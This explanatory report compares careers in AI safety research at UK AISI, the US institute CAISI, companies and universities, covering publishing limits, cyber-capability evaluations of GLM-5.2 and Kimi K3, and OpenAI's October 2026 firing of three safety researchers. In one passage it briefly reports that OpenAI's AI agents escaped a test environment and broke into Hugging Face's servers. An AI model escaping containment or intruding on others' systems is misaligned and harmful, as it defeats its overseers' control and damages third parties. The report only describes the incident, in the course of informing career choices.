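CAISI (2026) finished its evaluation of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the results nine days later, just over five weeks after news of the halt. The full 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also contains a good deal about American models. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards turning each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Mythos Preview reached 57% of the possible milestones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%.

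CAISI ran these tests on versions of the American models that ordinary customers cannot get, with some safeguards switched off. Five weeks into the pause, it published hacking scores for named American models, including one that Anthropic had at first considered too risky for general release. If officials wanted to keep such scores from the public, they did not withhold the ones used as comparisons in a report about a Chinese model.

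CAISI was more guarded about biology, as UK AISI has been. It said its test of cyber safeguards used 30 malicious requests and listed what they covered. For the biology test, it gave neither the number of questions nor the topics, but reported that GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models. The report has no section on censorship, which supports Khanna's complaint.

The Kimi K3 assessment came out even faster. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, in time to warn people before the weights were available. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.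 The institutes also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack.

It is less clear what the halt did stop. The last report on NIST's list devoted to American models is the joint report on o1 from December 2024, 18 months before the June halt. The halt therefore did not interrupt a steady series of such reports, although it may have blocked some that CAISI was preparing.

Officials may have exempted reports on Chinese models from the pause at the start, or they may have relaxed the pause after a few weeks. An exemption seems more likely, because every model report on NIST's list since June has been about a Chinese model. It would also fit the AI Action Plan and the political value of showing that Chinese models lag behind. But the public knows of the instruction only through the press and cannot check its wording.

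The halt does not seem to have affected guidance on how to test AI at all. The day after the Associated Press story, NIST published a draft by Maia Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which sets out common terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Two weeks later, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Such guidance need not reveal a company's secrets or anyone's scores. It can also give a researcher public credit. Hamin's draft names her as its author, whereas the GLM-5.2 report names only the institute.

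## Government compared with AI companies and universities

A researcher might turn down a government post on these grounds:

1. Later job prospects depend heavily on work that other people can read.
2. Government posts produce less of that work than posts at companies or universities.
3. The access and influence that come with a government post do not make up for the loss.

Each of the three claims is true of only some posts. Someone who expects to change jobs in a few years should avoid posts where all three are true.

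### Do later employers look for public work?

Research employers, including governments, often judge candidates by their publications. UK AISI's adverts, discussed earlier, are one example, and the American ones were if anything stricter. When NIST advertised for a research scientist at CAISI, it required "a track record of authorship on high-quality, peer-reviewed research" at both grades. It also read only the first two pages of a CV, which leaves little room to explain unpublished work.

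Other jobs call for experience and clearances that people mostly get through secret work rather than by writing papers. For a senior post testing AI models' hacking abilities, NIST wanted "expert-level offensive cyber tradecraft" and a current TS/SCI clearance, which covers top secret material and closely held intelligence.

Companies also use different hiring criteria. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post by a researcher about to join a company's safety team, attributes the career value of such a job to skills, prestige and pay. The researcher thought company safety teams judge work more by whether it improves safety than by conference papers.

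People do move from the British institute into good jobs. Jasmine Wang led a team there, then returned to OpenAI in 2025 and co-led work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. But Wang had already co-authored a report as an OpenAI intern in 2019, so her career is weak evidence of how someone who arrives with only a thesis would fare. A new graduate has few former colleagues to vouch for them, and probably needs public work the most.

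### Publishing from inside a company

Companies also have secrets to protect, so a government post does not always mean fewer papers than a company job. In 2025 seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had made it harder to publish, to protect its lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers delayed some papers by up to six months and blocked others. The restrictions covered sensitive details of Google's Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than a competitor.

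That second restriction could matter a lot to a safety researcher, whose job may include finding that the company's own model is less safe than another developer's. UK AISI has no product to protect, but it too has sometimes avoided comparing developers.

Rules also vary within a company. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, generally did not discuss unpublished research or collaborate with outsiders, while its alignment science team was more open. The author found publishing difficult at AI companies, and pointed out that their legal and communications staff are there to prevent bad outcomes rather than create good ones.

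Confidentiality can also outlast a company job. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and gave up shares worth 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company, according to *openai exodus*. He was still bound by a nondisclosure agreement. Later that year, staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns in public, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Miles Brundage, who also left OpenAI in 2024, gave publishing constraints as one of his reasons.

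OpenAI seems to have stopped using shares as leverage in May 2024. But a company researcher who owns shares that are hard to sell still has a financial reason to stay quiet after leaving, which a former official does not have.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang around the start of October.

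OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the break-in.

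Korbak said OpenAI told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and senior staff knew about the work. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

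Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues explain that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor.

OpenAI says the rules were clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without seeing the policies and the findings of OpenAI's own inquiry.

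None of the three is known to have lost their job over a paper. The dispute was about emails and conversations with outsiders, which a company's publishing rules might not cover. A British official who shared confidential material with an outsider could be in at least as much trouble.

### Freedom and access at a university

The claim that government posts yield less public work is most clearly true when they are compared with universities. A university does not normally vet a paper before its author submits it, and academics can usually choose their own topics. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* recommends a PhD for its freedom and as a way to learn which problems are worth studying. It also warns that most people would struggle to pursue risky ideas of their own at a company.

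The main drawback of working at a university is limited access to models. UK AISI offers its staff "pre-release access to multiple frontier models and ample compute", and companies give their staff deeper access to their own models. Academics mostly have to wait until a model is released, and may never see the reasoning it produces before answering. Some get more access by collaborating with a company, but the company may then want to review the paper.

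How much this matters depends on the topic. In its Model Transparency advert, UK AISI listed several projects that use models anyone can download, such as testing whether certain training methods produce bad behaviour. An academic with enough computing power could do much the same research and publish it without asking permission. Another project on the list would compare how easily people can monitor the reasoning of different companies' models, using reasoning text that several companies had supplied. That would be very hard for an academic, or for someone at a single company, to do.

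So government staff will usually publish less than academics, but those in UK alignment posts may publish as much as they would at an AI company. No count of papers per researcher is available to check either comparison.

### What staff say about access and influence

Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined UK AISI in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks in time to coordinate a response. He also thought that senior researchers willing to work close to policy were especially scarce. He had found safety work at companies uncomfortable because it also sped up AI progress.

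In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave for family reasons, Irving retracted his earlier view that most of the safety research he wanted to do would fit better inside an AI company, calling it "a bad take". He still thinks companies are the easiest place for work that needs full-scale training runs or complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. But he now believes their safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers could fill the gaps.

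Irving gave examples of influence. Within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the commitments for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The institute's results on Claude Mythos Preview later drew wide attention in the British and other governments. His view has some outside support. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) described the institute as a blueprint for other governments.

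But Irving wrote that much of the influence happens "behind the scenes", and he could only assure readers that it was real. A job applicant would also have to ask a hiring panel to trust that their influence was real. Exerting influence also took up his research time. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising on one research area and 20% on broader questions, but by the end the proportions had reversed. A junior researcher would probably do less advising and more research.

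Joseph Bloom, who leads the Model Transparency team, argued in online comments in 2026 that UK AISI staff have good incentives because they cannot have significant conflicts of interest, and because many senior staff could work at a leading AI company but choose not to. He conceded that some junior staff might want to impress the companies in the hope of a job.

Bloom also said that his team members write down what they expect before an experiment, keep observations separate from conclusions, and ask people inside and outside the institute to look for mistakes. He thought the pressure from above for high-quality work probably came from a fear of publishing something that later turned out to be wrong. That pressure should make the papers better, but it could also delay them.

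Both men were recruiting, Irving through invitations to apply at the end of his posts and Bloom for his own team. Irving's change of mind also suits his next project, a nonprofit for alignment research. Irving doesn't discuss limits on publishing in either post.

Less favourable accounts from former staff are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that people leave happy, because former UK officials need permission to write about their official work and few people in a small field want to offend an old employer. Some still speak publicly, such as Peter Wallich, once the institute's senior AI risk manager, who talked about the government's preparations for AI risks in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

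For a researcher who mainly wants to affect policy, access and influence can make up for a thin publication record. They help less in getting an academic job, unless the access leads to papers that nobody else could write.

### What career advisers mention

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, recommends government work for those who suit it. Its guide *AI policy in the US government* lists drawbacks that include long hours, low job security, high turnover and jobs that depend on which party holds power. These are all relevant to the US institute, which had three directors in 2026, but none is about publishing. The guide is mainly for people who want to work on policy, for whom papers may matter less.

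80,000 Hours' job-board page, *UK Government, AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's mission in a few lines and lists open roles. It does not mention publication limits either.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* is more helpful on this point, but only about companies. It warns of difficulty publishing, limits on speaking publicly and nondisclosure agreements that last after people leave. It describes government institutes as doing important outside testing but doesn't mention what their staff can publish. Someone relying on this advice could easily conclude that secrecy is a problem only at companies.

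### A new PhD with five offers

Suppose a new PhD in machine learning has worked on both language models and models that design proteins. She is a citizen of both Britain and the United States and has lived in Britain for more than ten years, so she could plausibly qualify for all five jobs. In December 2026 her choices might look like this:

| Post | What could appear under her name | Who could block it | What binds her after leaving |
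|---|---|---|---|
| UK alignment | Papers on methods and on models anyone can download | Her department; ministers; developers, for what they disclosed | Duties to protect official and company information; rules on her next job |
| UK chemical and biological risk | Perhaps general papers on methods or safeguards | The same people, plus officials who classify information | The same duties, plus secrecy about anything classified |
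| US model testing | Testing guidance and papers on methods; probably not results on American models | The head of NIST; developers; political leaders | Secrecy about classified and company information |
| Company | Papers that give little away to competitors | Managers, lawyers and communications staff | A confidentiality agreement, and perhaps shares she cannot easily sell |
| University | Nearly everything she finishes | Usually nobody, unless a partner or funder has a right of review | Only agreements she made with partners |

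The two British adverts include the same promise of "opportunities to publish and collaborate externally" in a standard list of benefits, so she should look at what each team does. Bloom's team says it shares its findings publicly as well as with governments and companies. In AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advert, which closed in September 2026, the reports are for senior officials and "other trusted partners", and the successful candidate must be able to work "with appropriate discretion". She might publish something in that job but should not count on it.

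The advert for the US post may be out of date. It listed writing research publications among the CAISI research scientist's duties, but NIST published it before the June 2026 halt to public reports on models. The terms also allowed for a one-year trial period, after which her job would end unless the agency certified that keeping her was in the public interest. She could be looking for work after a year with only unsigned reports to show employers.

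Pay is another factor in the choice. UK AISI expected to offer £85,000 to £95,000 for the alignment post, and more for exceptional candidates. NIST advertised a research post at CAISI in December 2025 for $120,579 to $195,200. AI companies pay their technical staff very well, and one reader who replied to the forum post thought money and status were the main reasons to work there.

If she hopes to become a professor, the university post is the safest choice and the UK alignment post is a reasonable alternative. She would need a stronger reason to take the chemical and biological post, such as wanting a long career in biosecurity. The company could suit her if she wants to work closely on one set of models and can accept that it may hold back a paper because it would interest a competitor. The US post is the hardest to judge, because a political decision could loosen or tighten the limits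 on what she can publish.

### Questions to ask before accepting

The answers will be more useful if they are about the particular team, and if she can check them with someone who has left it.

- What has this team published in the past two years, and which papers name their authors?
- How many drafts did reviewers refuse or delay for more than three months, and why?
- Who approves a paper? Is there a deadline, and can I appeal?
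- If a developer gives us access to a model, can it read our draft, ask for changes or stop publication?
- Could you move me to classified work later, and could I refuse?
- Which outside researchers may I talk to, about what, and where are those rules written down?
- What will I have to sign when I join and when I leave? Can I read it before I accept?
- If my main project stays private, what may I put on my CV, and will someone describe my contribution to a future employer?
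- For the US institute, does the 2026 instruction on public reports still apply, and does it cover papers under my own name?
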